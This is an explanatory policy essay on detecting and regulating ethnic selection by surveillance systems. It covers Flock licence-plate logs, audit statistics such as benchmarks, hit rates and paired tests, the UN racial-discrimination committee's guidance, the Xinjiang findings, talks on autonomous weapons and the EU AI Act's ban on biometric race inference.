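Flock asks officers to enter a reason for each search of its licence-plate network and stores the reason in an audit log. EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 American agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. In an analysis that went back to June 2024, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches with the word "roma" or a slur for Roma in the reason, often without naming a crime. Agencies ran another 400 searches that named Travellers, particularly Irish Travellers.

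To avoid overcounting, EFF excluded one agency that said the word was a person's name. It also left out "Romanian" and any use of "traveler" without a clear ethnic reference.

A log entry does not show why officers became interested in a vehicle, so the searches that EFF calls racist "by definition" were not necessarily ethnic selection. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, ran more than two dozen of them and said that all concerned one vehicle in a suspected contracting fraud. If so, the officers were looking for a suspect, and the slur shows their attitude to Roma but not how they picked the vehicle. The searches in Grand Prairie, Texas, look much more like ethnic selection. Officers there entered the slur six times while using Convoy, a feature that finds vehicles travelling together, and named no crime.

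Some of the police replies to EFF were about how officers word their reasons for a search. Police in Sacramento said they had reminded their team to be careful how they document those reasons. A police representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or a different term. An officer who follows that advice can run the same search again without EFF being able to find it.

Apparently none of the other agencies whose cameras these searches covered objected either. One set of searches by the sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, covered 14,467 plate readers in 1,233 networks. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone reads the logs. EFF reports that outside agencies commonly search a single city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month. At ten seconds per entry, reading 300,000 entries would take about 830 hours, or a month of full-time work for five people.

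### What the logs leave out

A log of reasons contains only what officers choose to type. The Wisconsin Examiner analyzed Wisconsin searches and found nearly 20,000 that gave only "investigation" as the reason, more than any other term. The Waukesha County sheriff's department entered "f", "freddy" and "hunt" as reasons and would not explain them.

When Flock added its menu of reasons in December 2025, it made typing a reason optional unless officers choose "Other" or their agency requires it (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). An officer looking for Roma can therefore choose "fraud" without typing a reason.

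The typed reasons have also become harder for outsiders to see. EFF could find so many agencies because a department's network log listed other agencies' searches of its cameras. Colwell (2025) announced in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, an email to police in Niles, Illinois, that these logs would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason. A website critical of Flock has published the email. Thomas wrote a day later that network logs included reasons, but WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reported in August 2026 that all three items had gone, as the email had said they would.

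Flock told WDRB that activists had used published logs to name undercover officers, and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained. That is a serious reason to hide officers' names, but a weaker reason to hide the word "roma". The searching agency still has the full entry, so anyone repeating EFF's study would have to request logs from thousands of agencies under different state disclosure laws.

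A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that officers who abuse the system cannot hide it, because nobody can alter the logs. Such logs are useful when the misuse shows up in what the software records automatically, such as who searched for which plate and when. WDRB counted more than 70 cases in which officers or staff faced investigation, discipline or arrest for misusing Flock, and internal audits were credited with finding most of them. Many of those accused had looked up partners or relatives.

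Ethnic selection leaves a different pattern in logs than stalking does. Police in Milwaukee check their logs for officers who search for the same vehicle several times in a short period or leave out case numbers, the Wisconsin Examiner reports. These checks could expose a stalker, but they would miss an officer who searches once for each of 50 Roma families' cars and enters a case number every time.

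An automated audit also depends on how the department defines misuse. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, were early testers of Flock's audit tool, according to Police Magazine. They had run more than 150 of the searches in EFF's study, giving reasons such as "roma crew burglaries". The department told EFF that these terms were the names of existing case files and were consistent with its policy against biased policing. An audit based on the department's reading of that policy would not count these searches as misuse.

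### Choosing a benchmark

The people officials select can be better evidence of ethnic selection than the reasons officials type. Police in South Wales have a phone app that compares a person's face with stored photographs, and the officer decides whom to scan. Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of scans but 7 per cent of the population, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group that campaigns against the technology.

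To compare the two groups, an auditor divides each group's share of scans by its share of the population, and then divides one result by the other. Taking the share of scans as 24 per cent gives

(24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) ≈ 4.2.

A black or Asian resident was thus about 4.2 times as likely to be scanned as any other resident, assuming that nobody was scanned twice. Dividing 24 by 7 gives 3.4, which is too low because it compares the group with the whole population, including the group itself.

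An auditor could use arrests as the benchmark instead. If black and Asian people made up 11 per cent of arrests, for example, the calculation would become

(24 ÷ 11) ÷ (76 ÷ 89) ≈ 2.6.

The population is the right benchmark for measuring the burden on residents but a poor one for judging officers' decisions, because it includes infants, people who rarely go out, and people in villages where officers seldom use the app. If minorities are younger and live mostly in city centres, officers who treat everyone they meet alike will still scan minorities at a higher rate per head.

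Arrest figures are closer to the mix of people police deal with, but police decide whom to arrest. Suppose northerners are 10 per cent of a town and break the law as often as anyone else, but police watch them twice as closely. They will make up about 18 per cent of arrests. If northerners are also 18 per cent of the people the same officers choose for face scans, the arrest benchmark gives a ratio of 1 and the audit shows no bias.

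The fairest benchmark for the decision to scan would be everyone officers stopped and could have scanned, so the force would have to record stops that did not lead to a scan. A second comparison would have to examine whom officers stopped in the first place. Big Brother Watch (2024) complained of a disparity in the South Wales trial data. The following year, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), watched the app in use during an audit. It gave feedback instead of formal recommendations because the pilot was "in its infancy", according to ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police*. London's Metropolitan Police began a trial with 100 officers in November 2026 and could still record stops without a scan from early in the trial.

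The choice of benchmark can greatly change the result for traffic stops. EFF reports that in Oak Park, Illinois, 84 per cent of drivers stopped in incidents involving Flock were Black, compared with 19 per cent of residents. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 22. But Oak Park borders Chicago, and many people who drive through it live elsewhere. If half the drivers on its roads were Black, the ratio would be about 5, which would still need an explanation.

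Very large ratios can also come from mismatched categories. Queen Mary University of London's *Arabic people nearly 50 times more likely to be stopped and scanned* reports that disparity in British police fingerprint scans in 2019 and 2020. Officers may count someone as "Arabic" by appearance, while a census counts people who describe themselves as Arab. Suppose a town has 100 people who call themselves Arab and 300 Kurds, Iranians and others whom officers would also label Arabic. If officers scan 1 per cent of everybody, they will record four scans of "Arabic" people, but the census will count only 100 Arabs. Arabs will then seem four times as likely to be scanned as everyone else, although officers treated everyone alike. This mismatch could explain part of a fifty-fold disparity, but hardly all of it.

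### Comparing hit rates

An auditor without a good benchmark can compare groups by hit rate, the share of searches that find what officers were looking for. If one group's hit rate is lower, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

Suppose officers on the bridge search 300 northerners and find smuggled goods on 15, and search 100 other drivers and find goods on 20. The hit rates are 5 and 20 per cent. This comparison does not depend on northerners' share of the traffic or on whether they smuggle more than other people. Officers could have found more goods by searching fewer northerners and more of the others, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they chose whom to search on the evidence alone.

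Statisticians object that comparing hit rates can mislead because of a problem called infra-marginality. Fairness depends on the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which an officer will search someone, but the hit rate is an average over everyone the officer searches, including people far above the threshold. Two groups can therefore have different hit rates even if officers apply the same threshold to both.

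Suppose officers search every driver with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying smuggled goods, regardless of ethnicity. Some of these drivers have a 15 per cent chance and the rest have a 75 per cent chance.

| | Searched, 15% chance | Searched, 75% chance | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 80 | 20 | 27% |
| Other drivers | 50 | 50 | 45% |

The test would suggest bias against northerners, although the officers used one rule for everyone.

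The test can also err the other way and miss unequal treatment. Suppose officers search northerners who have at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying goods, but other drivers only if the chance is at least 30 per cent. Half the northerners they search have a 15 per cent chance and half have a 65 per cent chance, while all the other drivers they search have a 40 per cent chance. Both hit rates are 40 per cent, so the test does not detect the different thresholds, even though officers would not have searched other drivers with a 15 per cent chance.

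An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing searches made on similar grounds, such as an anonymous tip or a nervous manner. A gap between ethnic groups among searches on the weakest grounds is more informative than a gap in the overall average, because those drivers are closest to the threshold for being searched. The comparison requires officers to record their grounds honestly before the search.

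Face recognition adds another difficulty because hit rates depend partly on how well the software recognises each group. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a test in which live cameras correctly identified about half the people on a watchlist, and were significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others. Suppose 2 per cent of the people scanned in each group are on the watchlist, and the software recognises 60 per cent of those who are Black and 45 per cent of the rest. The hit rates will be 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, so scanning Black people will look more productive even though they are no more likely to be on the watchlist.

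A hit also has to be an outcome that officials cannot create themselves. Xinjiang's officials had arrest quotas and could describe an argument with a neighbour as extremism. An auditor who counted each detention as a hit would have wrongly concluded that the officials were good at finding extremists.

### Changing only the name or face

In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of ethnicity and compares the results. This is easier with software than with people, who may remember the first case when they judge the second. If an auditor had changed only the nationality in applications scored by the Dutch benefits model, any change in the risk score would have come from nationality.

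Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 invented tenancy applications and submits each to a landlord's screening software twice, once with a northern name and once with another name. The software rejects both versions in 40 pairs, neither in 880, only the northern version in 60, and only the other version in 20. If names made no difference, the 80 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

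*Hearsay*, the 2026 study of medical questions with a missing picture, used this approach with general-purpose models. An auditor who had tested only one kind of patient would have missed how much some models' refusals depended on the patient's description. Such models can also answer the same request differently each time, so an auditor needs to repeat each version several times or may mistake random variation for bias.

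A name can suggest age, class or religion as well as ethnicity, so the auditor should use several names for each group. Changing a face is harder because an image editor used to alter a person's apparent ethnicity may also change the lighting or the person's expression or age, and any of these could cause a difference in the result.

A larger weakness of the test is that it can miss proxies for ethnicity. If the commander's rule stops cars registered in two northern districts, changing the driver's name will make no difference, and the system will pass. The auditor can repeat the test with a different district, but first has to suspect that the district matters. The commander can also switch the rule off while the auditor is there. An unannounced test on the system officers use is safer, as is copying its settings before the commander learns of the audit.

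A paired test of the software does not cover the officer who decides whom to scan. Sometimes a real event resembles a paired test. In Minnesota, part of the evidence of ethnic selection was that agents detained a Latino worker but left alone white people who had also shouted at them. Auditors can send matched drivers over the bridge in similar cars, but they need many trips to rule out chance, and the northern drivers risk being searched.

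### Ethnic data for audits

Auditors can read logs and test with invented files without a register of anyone's ethnicity. Benchmark and hit-rate tests do need ethnic information about the people selected, and United Nations bodies advise states to collect such data. But a list of northerners whom police have stopped would be as useful to the commander as to an auditor. A government can reduce the risk of misuse by limiting who provides the ethnic labels, who holds them and how long they are kept.

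One option is to let people voluntarily state their ethnicity on a form that goes to the auditor, not the police. Those with the most reason to fear the police may not reply. Suppose police scan 1,000 people, of whom 240 are northerners. If 25 per cent of the northerners and 60 per cent of the others return the form, the auditor receives 60 forms from northerners and 456 from other people. Northerners then appear to make up 12 per cent of those scanned instead of 24. If they are 7 per cent of the population, the odds ratio falls from 4.2 to about 1.7.

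Randomised response, a survey method, can make replying safer. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully whether they are a northerner, and on tails they answer "yes" whatever the truth. If a share p of them are northerners, the expected share of "yes" answers is

½p + ½.

If 62 per cent answer "yes", p is 24 per cent. A "yes" does not prove that someone is a northerner, because most people who answer "yes" are not northerners. The estimate is less accurate than one from a direct question, with more than twice the margin of error for 500 replies. People also have to trust that nobody saw how their coin landed.

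An officer acts on what a person looks like, so an audit of the officer's choice may need the ethnicity the officer perceived rather than the one the person reports. The officer can record their perception after the stop, but may falsify it to hide a pattern. Trained reviewers could instead label a sample of video, then delete the labels and their copies of the video.

Separate custody keeps ethnic labels away from the people who make the stops. The police replace each name with a random code and send the codes and outcomes to a statistics office. The people stopped send their answers about ethnicity to the same office under the same codes. The office joins the two files, returns only totals and destroys the joined file. The police hold the names but not the ethnic answers, so a commander could not list people by ethnicity without the office's file. This works only while the office can refuse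 to hand over that file, so the law should give it that power and set an early date for deletion.

Even totals can reveal a person's ethnicity. Suppose the office reports that police had scanned 40 people by Tuesday, including 7 northerners, and 41 by Wednesday, including 8. Anyone who saw Wednesday's scan can work out that the person scanned was a northerner. Publishing once a year and withholding very small counts makes this much harder. Police can still misuse a neighbourhood's total by sending more patrols there, so the published figures should describe what officers did, not where northerners live.

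If the government wants ethnic selection, it will not commission an honest audit, and collecting the data for one would only help the government. Outsiders then have to work with whatever records they can get, such as the leaked list of detainees from Aksu.

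## What United Nations bodies and weapons talks say

A government that selects people by ethnicity can refuse an audit, but it has probably promised other countries not to discriminate. More than 180 states, including China, Russia and the United States, have joined the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. It defines racial discrimination as any distinction based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin whose "purpose or effect" is to impair people's human rights. This definition covers the commander's red light at the hypothetical checkpoint, which is meant to discriminate, and can also cover a camera that misidentifies northerners by accident.

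### The convention and its committee

The 1965 convention has a treaty body, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), whose 18 independent experts monitor how states carry out the convention. They question states about their regular reports and publish criticism and advice. They also issue general recommendations, which explain how they interpret the convention. Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, calls these recommendations authoritative but not legally binding. States and complainants often cite them, and courts occasionally do. A person can complain to CERD only about a state that has accepted its complaints procedure, and neither China nor the United States has.

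The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* explains why racial profiling breaches the convention, even though the convention does not mention it. Article 2 requires states not to discriminate and to make sure that national and local authorities don't either. Article 5 guarantees equality before the law and freedom of movement. Under article 6, states must protect people from discrimination, give them a way to stop it, and let them seek compensation. The committee also argues that article 7, on education, requires states to train police to avoid profiling.

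CERD encourages states to consider letting victims enforce these rights collectively. Collective claims would suit the hypothetical checkpoint. A driver delayed there for two hours has little reason to sue alone and no way to show that the officers were following a rule, but a claim on behalf of 500 drivers could show the pattern.

### Two descriptions of racial profiling

CERD's General Recommendation 36 describes racial profiling in two ways. Paragraph 13 lists four elements common to other human rights bodies' definitions: the profiling is carried out by law enforcement authorities, lacks objective criteria or reasonable justification, is based on grounds such as race or ethnic origin, and takes place in a context such as immigration control or crime-fighting. In paragraph 18, CERD adopts a broader definition from a 2001 UN conference in Durban. That definition does not mention justification,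 and under it police engage in racial profiling if they rely on race "to any degree" as the basis for investigating someone.

The table applies both descriptions to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Paragraph 13 | Paragraph 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A red light for every northern driver | Profiling | Profiling |
| The Dutch border police profile of a fast-walking, well-dressed man who did not look Dutch | Profiling unless the state can justify it | Profiling |
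| A search for a northern man in a yellow coat whom a witness saw committing a robbery | Not profiling | Profiling, if read literally |
| Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model | Probably not covered, because tax officials ran it | Probably not covered |

Moeckli criticises paragraph 18 because of cases like the robbery. Police use predictive profiles to look for people who might be involved in a future or undiscovered crime, and descriptive profiles to look for whoever committed a particular crime. Moeckli considers descriptive profiles far less problematic and doubts that anyone can sensibly condemn a police practice without asking whether it had objective grounds.

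The criticism is fair, but CERD probably did not intend to forbid witness descriptions. In paragraph 49, which covers what police tell the public, it accepts that police may need to link a suspect's personal data to presumed race in a wanted notice. CERD could have said the same about searches.

For software, the broader definition still works better. If police can defend an ethnic alert by pointing to objective criteria, they will cite arrest figures, which heavier policing of northerners will have raised. Under paragraph 18, an inspector only has to check whether the system uses ethnicity. Lawmakers could adopt that rule and add a narrow exception for a recorded description of one suspect.

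### Proxies, feedback loops, face recognition and DNA

Paragraphs 31 to 36 cover algorithmic profiling, which CERD defines as any computerised search for trends, patterns or correlations in data. CERD warns that discrimination by such systems can be harder to notice and contest than discrimination by a person. It names four problems with data: the data may contain protected characteristics, contain proxies for them such as postcodes in segregated cities, be biased against a group, or be of poor quality.

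These problems call for different remedies. Correcting outdated or incomplete records makes a system more accurate, which helps if its purpose is legitimate. Deleting an ethnicity field or a postcode may make the system less accurate, so a police force that wants to find northerners will resist the deletion. CERD lists all four problems together without noting this conflict.

CERD also describes how predictive policing can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past policing has produced 60 arrests in the northern district and 40 in the other. Software divides 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to past arrests, and each patrol makes one arrest. The next year's arrests will again be 60 and 40, so nobody could tell from the arrest data that crime is equal. If the software instead sends 80 patrols to the district with more arrests, the northern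 district's total will rise to 80. CERD has similar concerns about the scores, often secret, that courts use when deciding on bail or prison.

Paragraph 35 comes closest to addressing deliberate selection. CERD expresses concern about the use of face recognition "to track and control specific demographic groups", and about governments keeping records of people's movements on the basis of protected characteristics. It also raises the separate harm that the technology is less accurate for some groups than for others. The paragraph treats face recognition mainly as a way of identifying individuals, whereas a "Uyghur alert" can work without identifying anyone.

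CERD's position on DNA is hard to apply as written. The committee says that DNA has no direct link with ethnicity or nationality and "therefore" condemns DNA profiling by states and police, especially at borders. Read literally, that condemnation covers matching a suspect's DNA to a bloodstain. Moeckli takes it to cover only tests meant to determine ethnicity or nationality, which is surely what the committee intended.

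Objecting to an ethnic DNA test at a border because it is inaccurate also offers weak protection against a persecutor, who may be content with a rough guess. The objection should not depend on inaccuracy, because someone may improve the test.

### Before a police force buys a system

CERD's recommendations on artificial intelligence begin at paragraph 58. CERD recommends that, before buying or using a profiling system, a state decide the system's purpose and regulate its "parameters and guarantees" as accurately as possible. This is the document's most useful recommendation for preventing ethnic selection because it can cover a system's settings as well as its software. For example, a state could publish a list of permitted alerts for its police cameras. Any other alert would then be a breach, even if a commander added it two years after delivery.

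Under paragraph 59, states should assess how face recognition affects human rights before using it, and consider a trial overseen by an independent body whose members reflect the diversity of the population. The stated aim is to reduce misidentification and profiling based on skin colour. A trial of a Uyghur alert that looked only at misidentification could end with a recommendation to add more Uyghur faces to the training data.

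CERD also wants researchers and civil society groups to have access to the code of police systems. At the invented checkpoint, they would find a classifier and an alert function, both of which could have innocent uses. They would need the settings and the audit log to discover the rule about northerners. They would learn even less from the code of a video search tool built on a model like CLIP. CERD's call to assess systems throughout their life is therefore more valuable than access to the code alone.

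Several other recommendations would help an auditor. States should disclose which systems they use, the data those systems rely on, and the safeguards in place. Police should record the reason, outcome, and ethnic data for each stop, and publish anonymised statistics. Oversight bodies should have a mandate to check public authorities' AI tools against the convention. If an assessment finds a high risk of discrimination, the state should take measures to avoid using the system.

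These safeguards depend on the state wanting an honest assessment. In China, the police ministry whose draft standard listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" would also commission the assessment. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) asks for independent oversight but has no power to set it up.

### When a company should not sell

CERD also addresses companies. States should encourage them to carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying possible harm, acting to prevent it, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. Paragraph 67 goes further. Where a company cannot mitigate the risk of discrimination, or the risk is too high, it "should not sell or deploy" the system. CERD adds that the reason may be "a planned or foreseeable use by a State". (The same paragraph refers companies to paragraph 27 for a list of data problems, but paragraph 27 is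 about hate speech. The list is in paragraph 32.)

The word "foreseeable" matters because suppliers often say that they do not control what customers do. A company that answered Suqian's tender for software to detect Uyghurs could not claim to be surprised by how the software was used. It is less clear what a maker of ordinary cameras should foresee. Its cameras may be harmless in one city but become part of an alarm triggered by ethnicity in another, so a seller would have to check the buyer's record, tender and other equipment.

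Paragraph 67 also covers a risk that better engineering cannot remove. If the buyer wants to detain northerners, the supplier can only leave out the function or refuse the sale.

Companies are not parties to the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, and the committee that monitors it, CERD, can only advise states to regulate them. The state with the most direct power over a supplier may be the one ordering the system. In February 2025, ADC Memorial cited CERD's General Recommendation 36 in opposing St Petersburg's plan for cameras that detect ethnicity, but the city had them running by August.

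General Recommendation 36 also covers only law enforcement, so it gives little direct guidance to benefits offices, landlords or hospitals. CERD acknowledges that AI can deepen discrimination in access to social services, but leaves the subject outside the document's scope. The convention itself is broader, because article 2 applies to all public authorities.

Two UN special rapporteurs on racism have looked beyond policing. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a subject, and their advice does not bind governments. In June 2020, Tendayi Achiume reported on racial discrimination in the design and use of new digital technologies. That report came before CERD's but did not focus on law enforcement, as Moeckli notes. Ashwini K.P., who later took the post, reported in 2024 on AI in policing, health care and education, and rejected the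 idea that technology is neutral.

### The Xinjiang assessment

On 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office published an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It found serious human rights violations and concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of members of these groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The assessment covered surveillance as well as the camps.

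China published a long reply alongside the assessment. The government said that the assessment relied on disinformation from anti-China forces, and that its measures in Xinjiang were a lawful response to terrorism and extremism and protected people of all ethnic groups. The reasons for detention given in the leaked Aksu list are hard to reconcile with that reply.

Some states proposed that the Human Rights Council debate the assessment. The proposal would not have condemned China or opened an investigation. On 6 October 2022 the Council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

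CERD acted the following month under its early warning procedure, which allows it to raise an urgent situation without waiting for a state's next report. It called on China to release everyone held arbitrarily in Xinjiang and to investigate the alleged abuses. China did not accept the findings behind that call. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said many of the problematic laws and policies were still in place.

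These findings have some practical value even without enforcement, because after August 2022 a company selling surveillance equipment to Xinjiang's police could hardly argue that discriminatory use was unforeseeable.

### Persecution as a crime

Ethnic selection can also be part of an international crime for which a court can imprison individuals. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists persecution as a crime against humanity and defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of a group's identity. The persecution must be connected to another crime under the statute, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. It must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a state's or organisation's policy, and the accused must know of the attack.

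Most ethnic selection does not amount to persecution. Holding northern drivers for two hours violates the 1965 convention, but it is not persecution unless it is accompanied by much graver abuse. If the commander's officers began sending the drivers to camps as part of a government campaign, the same red light could become a tool of that crime.

Prosecutors often struggle to prove that officials acted because of a group's identity. An alert rule set to "northerner" would be strong evidence of this, as would a log showing who created the rule and how many arrests followed. A system that used only proxies for identity would leave less direct evidence. Courts therefore have a reason to want settings and logs preserved, but police who expect a trial may want to delete them.

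The Rome Statute's rule for suppliers is narrower than CERD's advice. The statute makes a person liable for aiding a crime, including by providing the means, if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive who knew about the abuse but sold the software only for profit could argue that helping the persecution was not their purpose. In paragraph 67, CERD advises against the same sale even if the use was merely foreseeable, but ignoring that advice carries no criminal penalty.

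The International Criminal Court can normally try only crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member state's nationals. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to the court, but China, Russia and the United States, which are not members of the court, can each veto a referral. In 2020 the court's prosecutor declined to investigate a complaint by Uyghur exiles, mainly because most of the alleged crimes had taken place inside China.

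### Weapons that recognise people

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, which describes what it should attack, such as a tank or a radar station. The worry is that someone could write a profile that describes people and includes features the writer associates with an ethnic group.

Such an autonomous weapon would carry out all three steps of ethnic selection itself, giving its victim no chance to argue or show an identity card. By contrast, an officer at the hypothetical checkpoint still has to wave the car aside and may let the driver go. In Rwanda, killers spared a Tutsi woman four times when she showed them a Hutu card.

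In the earlier camera example, most of the people the software flagged did not belong to the group. Those people might lose an hour because of a camera error, but a weapon with the same error rates could kill them. An attacker who wanted to terrorise a town might not see those errors as a fault.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The proposal does not mention ethnicity, but it would rule out every ethnic target profile without anyone having to prove which features stood for which group.

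A weapon could still select an ethnic group through objects. If most northerners drove a particular type of van, a profile of that van would be a proxy for northerners. Another ICRC proposal would protect such vans by limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time, which a weapon might attack after it has returned to ordinary use.

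The ICRC's main argument, which does not concern ethnicity, is that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of unlawful killing. They might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also warns that police forces could acquire these weapons, though human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

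### Deliberate profiles in the draft rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, counted a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. The draft's rules would therefore still cover a weapon that selected people by ethnic traits, even if a person had written the target profile.

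The draft would have prohibited using these weapons against civilians. It also asked states to prevent and reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". That wording covers a weapon that mistakes farmers from one ethnic group for fighters more often than farmers from another, but not a profile that someone wrote to find members of that group, because that bias is intentional.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to preserve the draft's references to bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, argued for making the measures in that part of the draft legally binding. A binding duty to reduce unintended bias would not cover deliberate selection by ethnic traits, which would still fall under the rule against attacking civilians.

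Changes to a weapon after its approval are a more serious weakness. A drone might pass legal review with a target profile of tanks, and an officer could load a profile of people a year later. Under the December draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. In September 2026, France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the group's final report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. The American delegate said the group needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications.

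### The case against new rules

Russia told the September meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent, and that each state should decide how its forces keep control over them. The United States preferred to clarify how existing rules apply and to share practices voluntarily. India did not want rules to stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research, and asked for more time to deliberate.

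Russia's point about existing law has some merit for ethnic target profiles. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and a person's ethnicity does not show whether they are a fighter. A commander who used a weapon to kill northern civilians would be committing a war crime even if no new treaty mentioned target profiles.

But that law is mostly enforced after people have died. The ICRC's ban would also apply to development, so a state that joined could not lawfully build an autonomous weapon that targets people, even if it promised to use it only against soldiers. The ban would also give engineers and officers a simple rule to cite if someone asked them to write a target profile of a person.

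A ban would be hard to verify because the same drone might carry software for recognising tanks or people, and an inspector who saw the tank software would not know what the operator might load the next day. A ban would probably work best where armies keep records of their target profiles and someone outside the chain of command can read them. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, so police use in peacetime would need separate rules, as the ICRC's warning implies.

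### Where the talks stood in late 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report by consensus. Delegates from Austria, Panama and Switzerland regretted the report's omissions. The United Nations transcript records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

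By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations if one party keeps objecting.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names Russia as the country that blocked the mandate. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That figure is not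 directly comparable with the 76 in September, because it includes states that were only open to negotiating.

The conference instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can still block a binding protocol when the drafting ends.

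## Bans in European and American law, and their gaps

CERD can only advise states, but the European Union has a ban that carries fines. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of its AI Act has prohibited software that infers people's race from their faces, voices or other biometric data. The United States has no equivalent national law. People who challenge ethnic selection by American officials rely mainly on the Constitution and often have to prove that the officials meant to discriminate.

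### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide Article 5(1)(g) into five conditions. The ban applies only if a case meets all of them:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
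2. It is a biometric categorisation system, which means that it assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.
5. Its aim is to work out one of a few sensitive traits: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

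This list includes race but not ethnicity, whereas EU data protection law covers "racial or ethnic origin". A supplier could argue that the ban does not cover Uyghurs because they are an ethnic group and not a race. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. The supplier's argument would probably fail, since a ban that allowed a "Uyghur alert" would miss the best-known abuse of this technology. But the Commission's guidelines do not settle the point and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

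A feature does not count as biometric categorisation if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission's example is a shopping-site filter that categorises a customer's facial features to show how a product would look on them, and that has no use apart from the shop. An ethnicity field in a face recognition engine would not qualify for this exception, because the engine can match faces without it. Tevian, the Russian supplier, largely conceded this when it called its ethnicity function a "check mark" for many clients.

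The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers need this to check whether their training pictures include enough people from each group. The exception extends to the police and ends with the words "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A police lawyer could read those words as exempting every police system, including one that issues ethnic alerts.

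The Commission reads the exception more narrowly, to cover labelling and filtering datasets that the police lawfully hold. Its examples, none of which involves race, include sorting child abuse images by age, hair colour or scars to identify victims. However, police who lawfully recorded a week of street video and then sorted the stored faces by ethnicity would have a better argument for the exception than the commander with a live alarm, and this may be the most serious gap in the ban.

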